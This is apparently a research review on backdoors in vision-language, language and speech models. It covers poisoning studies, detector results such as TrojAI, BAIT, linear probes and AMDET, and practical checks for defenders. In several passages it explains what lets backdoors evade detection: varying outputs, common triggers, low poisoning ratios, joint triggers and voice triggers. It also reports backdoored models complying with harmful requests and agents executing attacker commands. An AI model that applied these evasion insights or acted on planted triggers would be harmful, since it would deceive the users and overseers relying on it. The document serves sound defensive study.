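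The size of an image trigger also matters. At a 1% poisoning ratio, where the patch failed completely, a picture blended faintly into the whole image made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 97.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that models learn a change more easily when it covers a large area. The same trigger worked only 64.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL.

Success also depends on the training method. With the patch at 5%, the attack in the last row of the table succeeded 45.7% of the time when the researchers trained only the language model and 98.4% of the time when they trained every component. A defender who learned the poisoning ratio would therefore still know little about whether the backdoor worked.

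### Text overwhelms the image in joint triggers

*BackdoorVLM* also includes four attacks whose triggers combine text and an image. The refusal attack described earlier, in which the model ignored the image, was typical. In the refusal, suffix and harmful-request attacks, the text alone worked at least 98.3% of the time on both models, while the image alone worked at most 3.6% of the time.

This is probably because the model learns whichever part is easier. At this ratio it couldn't learn a patch even when the patch was the whole trigger, so it was unlikely to rely on one when a text trigger was also available. Longer training didn't correct the imbalance. Walmer and colleagues did get models to require both parts by adding correctly answered examples that contained only one.

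Attacks that made the model mistake one concept for another relied more on the image part of the trigger. In an attack modeled on Walmer and colleagues' design, LLaVA-1.5 made the intended mistake 22.6% of the time with only the text part, 9.7% with only the image part and 36.4% with both. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 14.5%, 11.2% and 26.5%. For both models, the combined rate is only slightly above the sum of the separate rates, so two weak triggers acting independently could account for much of the effect.

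*BackdoorVLM* measured attack success and not detection, so it doesn't show how often a search of the text alone would find these backdoors.

### A count instead of a ratio

For language models, the poisoning ratio may be the wrong quantity to measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the largest models more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

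The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. An attack counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50, which means the text became much less predictable. The increase ended above 200 in all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoning ratio was about 20 times lower for the larger model.

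The pattern also held for a backdoor whose output, unlike gibberish, depends on the input. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. At poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 5%, the models learned the switch after about the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack's success.

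When a large share of each training batch was poisoned, the models needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning takes a number of separate updates. Further training on clean text weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviors need more examples.

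Data filters have a harder time when the number of poisoned examples stays constant as the dataset grows. Tran and colleagues proved that their spectral filter works if the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart. With 250 poisoned examples in a group of 100,000, the required distance is about 49 standard deviations. In a group of 10 million, it is about 490. This condition is stricter than necessary, but it illustrates how adding clean data can make poisoned examples harder to detect without weakening the backdoor.

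Scanning the finished model doesn't necessarily become harder in the same way. In the analysis of BAIT, for example, the poisoning ratio nearly cancels out once the model has learned the attacker's sentence. Souly and colleagues tested no detectors, so their experiments don't show how detection changes with scale.

### More poisoning has mixed effects on detection

TrojAI provides more direct evidence on finished models. For most rounds of the program, Reese and colleagues used decision trees to find which properties of a model predicted whether a detector that performed well would judge it correctly. Six of the rounds include evidence on the amount of poisoned data.

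| Task and date | Effect of more poisoned data on detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | Unclear |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | No noticeable effect |
| Question answering, September 2021 | Fell from 87.5% to 78.5% |
| Android apps, November 2023 | Rose from 60.0% to 89.8% |
| Network traffic, March 2024 | Rose from 61.9% to 94.1% |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | No noticeable effect |

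The two increases are weak evidence because the 60.0% for Android apps comes from only 20 judgments and the 61.9% for network traffic from 21. For image classification, the amount of poisoning shifted accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but the final report is inconsistent about the direction. Its detailed results describe heavily poisoned models as harder to detect, while its conclusion for the same round lists lightly poisoned models as harder.

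The fall in the question-answering round is based on over 2,000 judgments and is more surprising, since one might expect heavier poisoning to make a backdoor easier to detect. This may be because more poisoned examples teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct. But nobody varied the amount of poisoning alone in these rounds, so another difference between the models could be responsible.

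The effect of trigger type also changed from round to round. In the September 2022 image round, accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when none of their triggers was a photo filter. A filter changes the whole picture, so these detectors did better on large triggers than on small shapes. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, fails when the trigger is too large. The teams used various methods, including weight analysis, and a method that never reconstructs the trigger doesn't need it to be small.

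In the September 2021 question-answering round, detection accuracy was 76.7% when the trigger was a phrase and 88.9% otherwise. In the round on finding names in text, accuracy was 47.1% for models with one kind of single-word trigger and 90.0% for the other models. By the August 2023 question-answering round, no trigger setting made a noticeable difference.

### When the attacker's text can come later

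In a further TrojAI experiment, Reese and colleagues tested how the design of a backdoor affects linear probes. They used 40 language models, each with one or more backdoors that had a fixed trigger and a fixed target text. They trained their probes on prompts with the known trigger, so the results show how detectable a backdoor is when the trigger is already known. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, built a probe without any triggered examples.

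They cut off each triggered prompt right after the trigger and recorded the model's activations at the last token. A prompt counted as positive if the target appeared within the next 50 tokens of the model's answer. The probe's direction was the average activation for positive prompts minus the average for the others. They trained one probe at each layer and kept the highest AUC for each backdoor.

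The mean AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. Nearly all of the variation came from where the training examples put the target. The mean AUC was 0.998 when the target came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger.

The poisoned share of the training data had almost no correlation with AUC (−0.01 with one set of clean prompts and 0.05 with another). Reese and colleagues tested only 1% and 2%, so doubling a small share made no visible difference, but the result can't be extended to shares such as 0.01% or 20%. Trigger length was also only weakly correlated with AUC (about 0.15).

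The position of the target probably matters because the probe measures the model's state at the end of the trigger. If the target comes next, that state has to encode it, but if the target can come later, the state may encode an ordinary word instead.

The labels may also account for some of the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 triggered ones, and the target appears within 50 tokens for 60% of the triggered prompts. The other 400 then count as negatives, along with the clean prompts. A probe that recognized the trigger perfectly but couldn't predict when the target would appear would have an AUC of (1,000 + 400 × 0.5) / 1,400, or about 0.86, which is close to the average Reese and colleagues found.

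Attack success is a weaker predictor of detectability than the correlation of about 0.8 across all the backdoors suggests. The correlation was 0.48 among backdoors with an immediate target and −0.20 among the others. The overall figure is high mainly because backdoors with an immediate target tended both to work better and to be easier to detect. Four made-up backdoors show how this can happen.

| Position of target | Attack success | AUC |
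|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 96% | 0.997 |
| Immediate | 98% | 0.999 |
| Anywhere later | 40% | 0.88 |
| Anywhere later | 60% | 0.85 |

The correlation across all four backdoors is 0.90, but of the two with a later target, the more successful one is harder to detect. Weakening a backdoor without moving its target might therefore do little to help an attacker evade this kind of probe.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

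Most tests of detectors use backdoors that nearly always work, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. If a trigger works 20% of the time, an attacker who can try it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

Reese and colleagues tested detectors on models whose backdoors were too weak for the official test sets. For question answering, they measured attack success with an F1 score, which is 1 when the model always gives the attacker's answer. The official models all scored above 0.75, while most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. They ran every detector the teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so the weak backdoors were almost as easy to detect as the strong ones.

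The result for large language models was quite different. The official models had backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors scored a perfect AUC of 1.0 on them. On 12 models whose backdoors all fell short of 95%, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The exact figures are unreliable with so few models, but a perfect score clearly did not guarantee good results on slightly different backdoors.

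BAIT was probably among the four, since it also had a perfect score in that round. Its theory suggests why it could miss weak backdoors. If the triggered model in the earlier example gave the whole target with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, the guaranteed average probability of the last token would fall from 0.78 to about 0.27, far below the 0.9 that BAIT's score must exceed. The true probability can be higher than the guarantee, so BAIT might still detect the backdoor. Reese and colleagues don't identify which detector did worst.

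The question-answering models were smaller and their detectors used different methods, so it is hard to say which difference explains the contrast. Defenders should probably not assume that a scanner tested on reliable backdoors will find unreliable ones.

### A bound on how much a backdoor changes

Each of these experiments varies one or two properties of a backdoor. A theoretical result in the TrojAI final report combines several properties in one formula. The result concerns the task distance, d, between the normal distribution of inputs and outputs and the distribution that a backdoored model has in effect learned. d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

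The bound uses four quantities:

- Pr(B) is the share of normal inputs on which adding the trigger would set off the backdoor.
- κ is Pr(B) divided by the share of normal inputs that already look like triggered ones. A large κ means the trigger is rare in ordinary use.
- β describes how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoor distribution. It is their weight divided by Pr(B), before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.
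- Δ measures how different the triggered cases are in the two distributions once their overall frequency is set aside. It mostly reflects how much the trigger changes the output, and runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap.

The rescaling factor is Z = 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β Pr(B). As long as κβ is at least 1, the distance satisfies

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) Pr(B).

Suppose the trigger works on half of all inputs (Pr(B) = 0.5) and β = 0.1. The table compares a rare trigger with a common one, for a backdoor that changes the output slightly and one that changes it completely.

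| κ | Normal inputs containing the trigger | Z | Distance if Δ = 0.2 | Distance if Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.045 | 0.044 to 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 5% | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

A subtle output hardly helps the attacker with the rare trigger, because most of the distance comes from the triggered inputs themselves, which are much more common in the backdoor distribution than in ordinary data. With the common trigger, a subtle output can reduce the distance from 0.05 to 0.01. In this example, triggered inputs make up 5% of both distributions and only the outputs differ, so the distance is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

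A varied output can therefore hide a backdoor much better when the backdoor's trigger is common in ordinary inputs. The triggered outputs need to resemble normal ones, not just vary. A hidden question with plausible answers should have a low Δ, but a class shift that gives every picture a wrong label has a Δ near 1, even though its output varies.

A common trigger can also expose the backdoor, because ordinary users will set it off. With κ = 10, someone who tests the model on 200 normal inputs should expect about 10 to contain the trigger. Whether they notice the backdoor depends on how odd the model's answers to those inputs look.

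The bound also suggests that the poisoning ratio matters. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), which uses the same quantities, gives the ratio as β/(1 + β), so β = 0.1 corresponds to about 9%. The paper recommends keeping β above 1/κ because a very small β makes the backdoor harder to learn. If the attacker keeps the rare trigger but lowers β to 0.01, a ratio of about 1%, the distance for Δ = 0.2 falls to between 0.001 and 0.005. Lowering the ratio can therefore reduce the distance more than choosing a common trigger, provided that the model still learns the backdoor. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that a large model often will.

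Reese and colleagues treat task distance as determining how detectable a backdoor is, but their formula doesn't give a detection rate or an AUC. The distance describes cases drawn at random, whereas many detectors search for unusual ones. For example, BAIT can find a fixed sentence planted at a low ratio, even though the task distance is small. The distance is probably most informative about detectors that compare a model's general behavior or weights with those of clean models.

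A backdoored model's distance from a clean model grows if slightly altered copies of the trigger also work, because the backdoor then affects more inputs and Pr(B) rises. The distance also grows if training changes the model's answers on inputs with no trigger. A precise backdoor avoids both effects, and poisoning alone can produce one. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking triggers usually failed to set off the backdoor.

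### Effects by type of detector

The table below summarizes the evidence on how each property changes detection. "Harder" means the property makes backdoors harder to detect, and "theory" marks entries that rest on a proof or calculation. "Unclear" means results conflict or the comparison also changed something else. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far provides evidence. The last row covers TrojAI results that pool several kinds of detector.

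| Detector | Lower poisoning ratio | Lower attack success | Larger trigger | Joint trigger | Output varies with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | – | – | – | Harder | Harder for most methods |
| Trigger inversion | – | Unclear | Harder | Harder, especially when searching one channel | Harder when the search assumes one target |
| Target inversion (BAIT) | Little effect (theory) | Harder (theory) | – | Little effect, tested in text only | Harder |
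| Linear probes | Little effect between 1% and 2% | Unclear | Little effect | – | Little effect for insecure code |
| Weight scans | – | – | – | Unclear | – |
| Training-data filters | Harder for spectral signatures (theory) | Unclear | Little effect for CLIP | – | Unclear |
| TrojAI detectors, pooled | Unclear | Slightly harder for question answering, sometimes much harder for large language models | Unclear | – | – |

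## What to do when the trigger's channel is unknown

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which channel the trigger was in. A defender usually has to decide whether to look for a sticker, a word, a voice or some combination of them. The table compares four strategies.

| Strategy | Access needed | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search each channel alone | Model parameters, some clean inputs | One search per channel, often with different tools | Joint triggers |
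| Search the channels jointly | Model parameters, some clean inputs | One search, but a harder one to get working | Varying outputs, and triggers that do nothing until they are complete |
| Search the shared embedding space | Model parameters, sometimes a clean model for comparison | About five minutes for a CLIP text encoder | Varying outputs, and hits that match no real input |
| Use signals that ignore the channel | Weights, activations or token probabilities | From a millisecond to many minutes | Different for each signal, and often no clue to what the trigger is |

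Searching each channel separately is the simplest strategy, but it may still take a lot of work. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for images often failed on language, and that adapting methods to a new domain took teams significant work.

If there is time for only one search, a joint search is probably the better choice, since Sur and colleagues' joint search found single-channel triggers almost as well as their single-channel searches did. With three channels, a trigger could involve any of seven combinations (2³ − 1). A joint search can in principle cover all seven, because it can put harmless content in any channel the trigger doesn't use. However, each extra channel gives the search another way to change a clean model's answer, so false alarms would probably increase.

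Signals that don't depend on the trigger's channel, such as those linear probes detect, avoid this problem, but researchers have tested most of them only on single-channel models.

### A hit in the embedding space may match no real input

A model turns each word into a vector, but not every vector corresponds to a word. Suppose a tiny vocabulary has words at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A search over all vectors might find that (0.5, 0.5) triggers the backdoor, but no word has that vector, and the words with the nearest vectors might not trigger it. The image vectors from Sur and colleagues' joint search had the same problem.

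AMDET, a scanner for the text encoders of CLIP and similar models, searches this space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, built it after noticing that a trigger makes the output vectors for all the words in a prompt unusually alike. The defender inserts an unknown vector v near the start of about 4,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts it to minimize

−A(v) + λD(v) + γK(v).

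A is the similarity among the output vectors within each prompt. D is the similarity between the suspect model's outputs with and without v, and K is the similarity between the suspect model's outputs and those of a presumably clean model when both receive v. The search therefore looks for a vector that makes the output vectors within each prompt similar and changes the outputs, but only in the suspect model. It does not need the trigger or target. The clean model is essential, since AMDET detected nothing when the researchers removed the K term.

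The search also succeeded on OpenAI's official CLIP model, which has no known planted backdoor. When Wang and colleagues gave the resulting vector to an image generator, the generator drew nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. To filter out such natural triggers, AMDET measures how the loss curves around v. The loss forms a smooth bowl in backdoored models but is irregular in clean ones, so AMDET requires at least 80% of the curvature values to be positive.

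Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models. Its average detection rate was 89%, and a scan took about five and a half minutes. False alarms varied by model. In one test on CLIP, AMDET detected 275 of 300 backdoored models, but the reported precision implies that it also flagged about 40 of 300 clean ones. On SigLIP, a similar model, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoored models. All the triggers were text, and each led to one fixed target.

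After a hit, a sensible next step is to look for a word or picture that has the same effect as the vector, then try it on the suspect model and on some clean models. If it works only on the suspect model, that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the vector alone. A failure doesn't clear the model, because the word or picture may be a poor match for the vector.

Finding a trigger in one channel doesn't establish which channel to guard. *FreqDoor* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, warns that single-channel defenses can weaken when a trigger is encoded in one channel and activated through another. Blocking a trigger word may therefore not be enough, since an image may also set off the backdoor, as in Wang and colleagues' *Under the Skin*.

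### Replacing one channel at a time

A defender with a suspicious input can often work out where the trigger is without access to the model's parameters. Suppose the street-scene model reports a speed-limit sign in a photograph that doesn't contain one. The defender can do the following:

1. Run the same photograph and question again, to check that the bad answer is repeatable.
2. Replace the photograph with an ordinary one and keep the question.
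3. Restore the photograph and replace the question with an ordinary one.
4. Replace both.

The table shows whether the bad answer should remain in each case, assuming the backdoor works perfectly and the original input contained both a sticker and a trigger word.

| Kind of trigger | Nothing replaced | Photograph replaced | Question replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Yes | No | Yes | No |
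| Text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Either channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint | Yes | No | No | No |

Each kind of trigger has its own pattern, but if the input contained only the sticker, an either-channel trigger would look exactly like an image trigger. The test identifies only what set off the backdoor on that input, so it can miss other things that would also set it off.

A trigger that the attacker designed to be joint may behave mostly like a text trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, text still dominated after the researchers added training examples that contained only half the trigger. This is a reason to start with the text when searching one channel at a time.

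The replacements should be ordinary inputs, because a clean model may behave strangely when it receives a blank picture or a string of random words. They should also come from a different source than the suspicious input, because the original source might have put the trigger in everything it sent. It is worth using several replacements for each channel and comparing how often the bad answer appears. The number of versions doubles with each added channel, from four with two channels to eight with three and 16 with four.

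### When a clean model's answer would change too

The test is easy to interpret if the bad answer is always "A speed-limit sign", but much harder if the backdoor makes the model answer a hidden question. In the table, the user asks for the nearest object, and the sticker makes the suspect model name the second-nearest.

| Photograph | Suspect model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in front of a van, with the sticker | "A van" | "A cyclist" |
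| Pedestrian in front of a bus, no sticker | "A pedestrian" | "A pedestrian" |

The useful evidence is that the suspect model disagrees with the trusted model about the first photograph but agrees with it about the second. A change in the suspect model's answer is not evidence by itself, because replacing the photograph changes the trusted model's answer too. A defender can therefore use the same truth table to record whether the two models disagree, rather than whether the suspect model gives a particular bad answer.

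A single disagreement between the suspect model and a trusted model is weak evidence of a trigger, because clean models also disagree. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 20% of inputs. The defender could keep the suspicious photograph and ask ten new questions about it, then keep the suspicious question and ask it about ten new photographs. If the models disagree nine times with the photograph and twice with the question, the trigger is probably in the photograph. If the models had an independent 20% chance of disagreeing on each input, they would disagree on nine or more out of ten about four times in a million.

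The models' disagreements on different questions about the same photograph may not be independent, because a dark or cluttered photograph could confuse one of the models whatever the question. A good control is another photograph of the same scene, taken separately so that it is unlikely to contain the trigger. If the models agree on the new photograph, the difficulty of the scene did not cause the disagreements.

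A joint trigger with a varying output is the hardest case. Neither set of ten would show more disagreement than usual, because each contains only half the trigger. The defender could crop the photograph or reword the question slightly and hope to keep both halves. But a clean model that had made an ordinary mistake would probably repeat it on these near copies too. To tell a backdoored model from a clean one, the defender has to guess which details form the trigger and add them to unrelated inputs.

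The trusted model also has to be free of the same backdoor. A model from the same family will disagree with the suspect model less often for harmless reasons, but it is more likely to share the tampered data or weights. A model from another developer is less likely to share the backdoor, but the defender will need more controls to account for ordinary differences between the two models. If no trusted model is available, people can check the answers they are able to judge. These are inferences from how the backdoors work, and I know of no experiment that has tested the whole procedure.

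### Channels missing from the list

A defender can replace only the channels they have thought of, and a single input may carry several kinds of information. A recording, for example, contains both words and a voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models, using one person's natural voice as the trigger. The backdoor activates whenever that person speaks, so nobody has to add anything to the recording.

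The backdoored transcription model Whisper-medium replaced one target actor's words with "I am hacked" in 90.2% of new recordings, and did the same in 1.7% of recordings of other people. On another model, Parakeet, the rates were 97.0% and 0%. The backdoor was less reliable when the target was one of four other actors, working between 50% and 68% of the time on Whisper-medium.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a backdoor whose output varies. They trained Whisper-medium to add or remove a "not" when the target spoke, so that "I didn't approve it" would become "I did approve it". This worked in 35% of suitable recordings, compared with 3.4% for a model without the backdoor.

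Many voice assistants transcribe speech and then pass the transcript to a separate language model. The transcript doesn't record whose voice it was, so a defender who checks only the text can't see a trigger that depends on the speaker's voice. The defender needs to keep the audio and treat the voice as a separate channel.

Voice triggers are in one way easier to test for than stickers, because the likely targets are real people. A company could transcribe recordings of its executives with the suspect model and with an unrelated one. If the backdoor reverses 35% of suitable sentences, ten such sentences would have about a 99% chance of including at least one reversal. Noticing the reversal would be harder, because the two models would also disagree for ordinary reasons. Such disagreements produced a word error rate of 11% when Krčo and colleagues compared their model's transcripts with those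 of a larger Whisper model, so they checked only the places where a "not" should appear or disappear. A defender wouldn't know to do that.

For speech, the equivalent of a neutral photograph is the same sentence in a different voice. One anonymization program transcribes a recording and generates a new one in another voice. For two targets and two models, it cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.6% or less. When the attacker prepared for this program during training, the rate rose to 53–91%. Having a colleague read the sentence aloud might be a better control, since the attacker couldn't prepare for every voice.

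Krčo and colleagues describe other researchers' use of inaudible ultrasound, the acoustics of a particular room and emotional tone as triggers. Some triggers are spread over several turns of a conversation, and in one case the trigger is fine-tuning the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes a backdoor in the model's structure that can let one user's input change or reveal another user's output when a server processes their requests in the same batch. Replacing every part of the affected user's own input would not reveal the source.

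### How false alarms add up

Checking more channels usually means running more tests, and each test can flag a clean model. If n independent tests each have a false alarm rate of a, the share of clean models that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, together flag 14.3% of clean models, and four flag 18.5%. The total is lower if the tests tend to flag the same clean models, for example because of natural triggers.

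Suppose a defender scans 10,000 models, 1% of which have backdoors, with a detection rate of 88%.

| | 5% false alarms | 14.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 88 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Clean models flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 1,412 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 6% |

Extra tests should also catch more backdoors, but this helps little. Even if the three tests together caught all 100 backdoors, fewer than 7% of the flags would be correct. Similarly, AMDET's precision in the CLIP test was 87% because half the models had backdoors, and it would fall to between 6% and 7% if only 1% did.

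One remedy is to make each test stricter. Three independent tests with false alarm rates of 1.7% have a combined rate of about 5%, although each will miss more backdoors. Another remedy is to use a second test only to confirm the first. If each has an 88% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, the second test would confirm the flags on about 77 backdoored models and 25 clean ones. About three-quarters of the confirmed flags would be right, but the combination would miss 23 backdoors instead of 12. The second test should work differently from the first, since two trigger searches could easily find the same natural trigger.

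The 1% is an assumption, and the true share could be much lower. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique. Scans of public repositories don't establish the true share either. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a commercial scanner called Guardian flagged 51,700 models on Hugging Face for all kinds of unsafe or suspicious content. Some contained structures that looked like backdoors, but nobody had publicly shown that a trigger could activate them.

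### An order of checks

Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. They also recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before organizations use them in critical systems. A TechRadar article adds that model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code.

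These recommendations don't include an order of steps. The orders below are inferences from the resources each method needs and the backdoors it can miss. They generally put checks that need few resources and don't depend on the channel before more demanding ones that do.

A company that owns its training data could proceed as follows:

1. Record where each dataset and the starting model came from, and who was able to change them.
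2. Filter the data, using a separate clean model to look for implausible answers.
3. Train the model and scan it as if someone else had made it, because the starting model may already have had a backdoor.
4. Search the training data for any trigger that the scan suggests.

A big advantage of owning the data is that you can check a scan's result against it. If a scan flags the word "consider" as a trigger and the data contain 200 strange answers to questions with that word, the flag is probably right. If those answers look normal, a natural trigger or a backdoor in the starting model becomes more likely.

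Someone who downloads a finished model can't do this and has to rely more on the model's origin:

1. Get the files from the original publisher and compare their cryptographic fingerprints with the published ones. A match shows that nobody changed the files afterwards, but not that the publisher was honest.
2. Check the model's structure, or load the weights into a trusted copy of the code for that design.
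3. Run the cheap scans of the weights, especially if the original model is available for comparison.
4. Search for a fixed output, then search the channels jointly.
5. Try any suspected trigger on real inputs and on clean models before rejecting the model.

Checking the model's structure comes early because later scans can miss a backdoor there and retraining may not remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean images. A backdoor in the structure still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary one worked less than 2% of the time. Reading the code is not a reliable check, since only 37% of professional reviewers in a related study noticed an added structure. Using a trusted copy of the code removes the need to spot the backdoor, as long as the tools that compile the model are also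 trustworthy.

A downloader who plans to fine-tune the model on clean data may remove a backdoor without finding it. In Krčo and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on clean speech cut the success rate of the voice backdoors in Whisper-medium to 2.3% or less. But on a model from the Qwen family, fine-tuning on one of the same datasets only lowered the average success rate from 46% to 32%. Fine-tuning is therefore useful as an extra step, but it doesn't replace the others.

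For a customer who uses a model through an API, limits on what the model may do should come first:

1. Restrict the model's access to money, files and commands.
2. Ask the provider where the model came from and how it was tested, and repeat important checks when the version changes.
3. Compare answers to important requests with those of a model from another provider.
4. When the two disagree in a suspicious way, replace one channel at a time.
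5. Keep the original images and recordings, not just transcripts, so that this is possible later.

Some APIs return more than an answer, which allows other checks. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) describes a detector for CLIP that uses text to check suspicious images and needs only the vectors that the encoders return.

The other two defenders should limit their models too, because a limit works even when every detector has missed the backdoor. In another experiment by Krčo and colleagues, a backdoored Whisper-medium added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 93% of the target's transcripts. When four AI agents without backdoors received transcripts containing the request, they made the transfer 48% to 82% of the time, depending on the agent. A rule outside the model requiring a person to approve each transfer would have given the company a chance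 to stop it, whether the trigger was a voice, a word or a picture.

The same reasoning applies to agents that can run programs. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Running such an agent in an isolated environment, without passwords or unrestricted internet access, would limit the damage.

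Limiting a model's actions does little about backdoors that only change what it tells people. If the model removes a "not" from a transcript or slants a summary, the harm happens when somebody believes it. For tasks like these, the defender still has to compare the model's output with an independent source.
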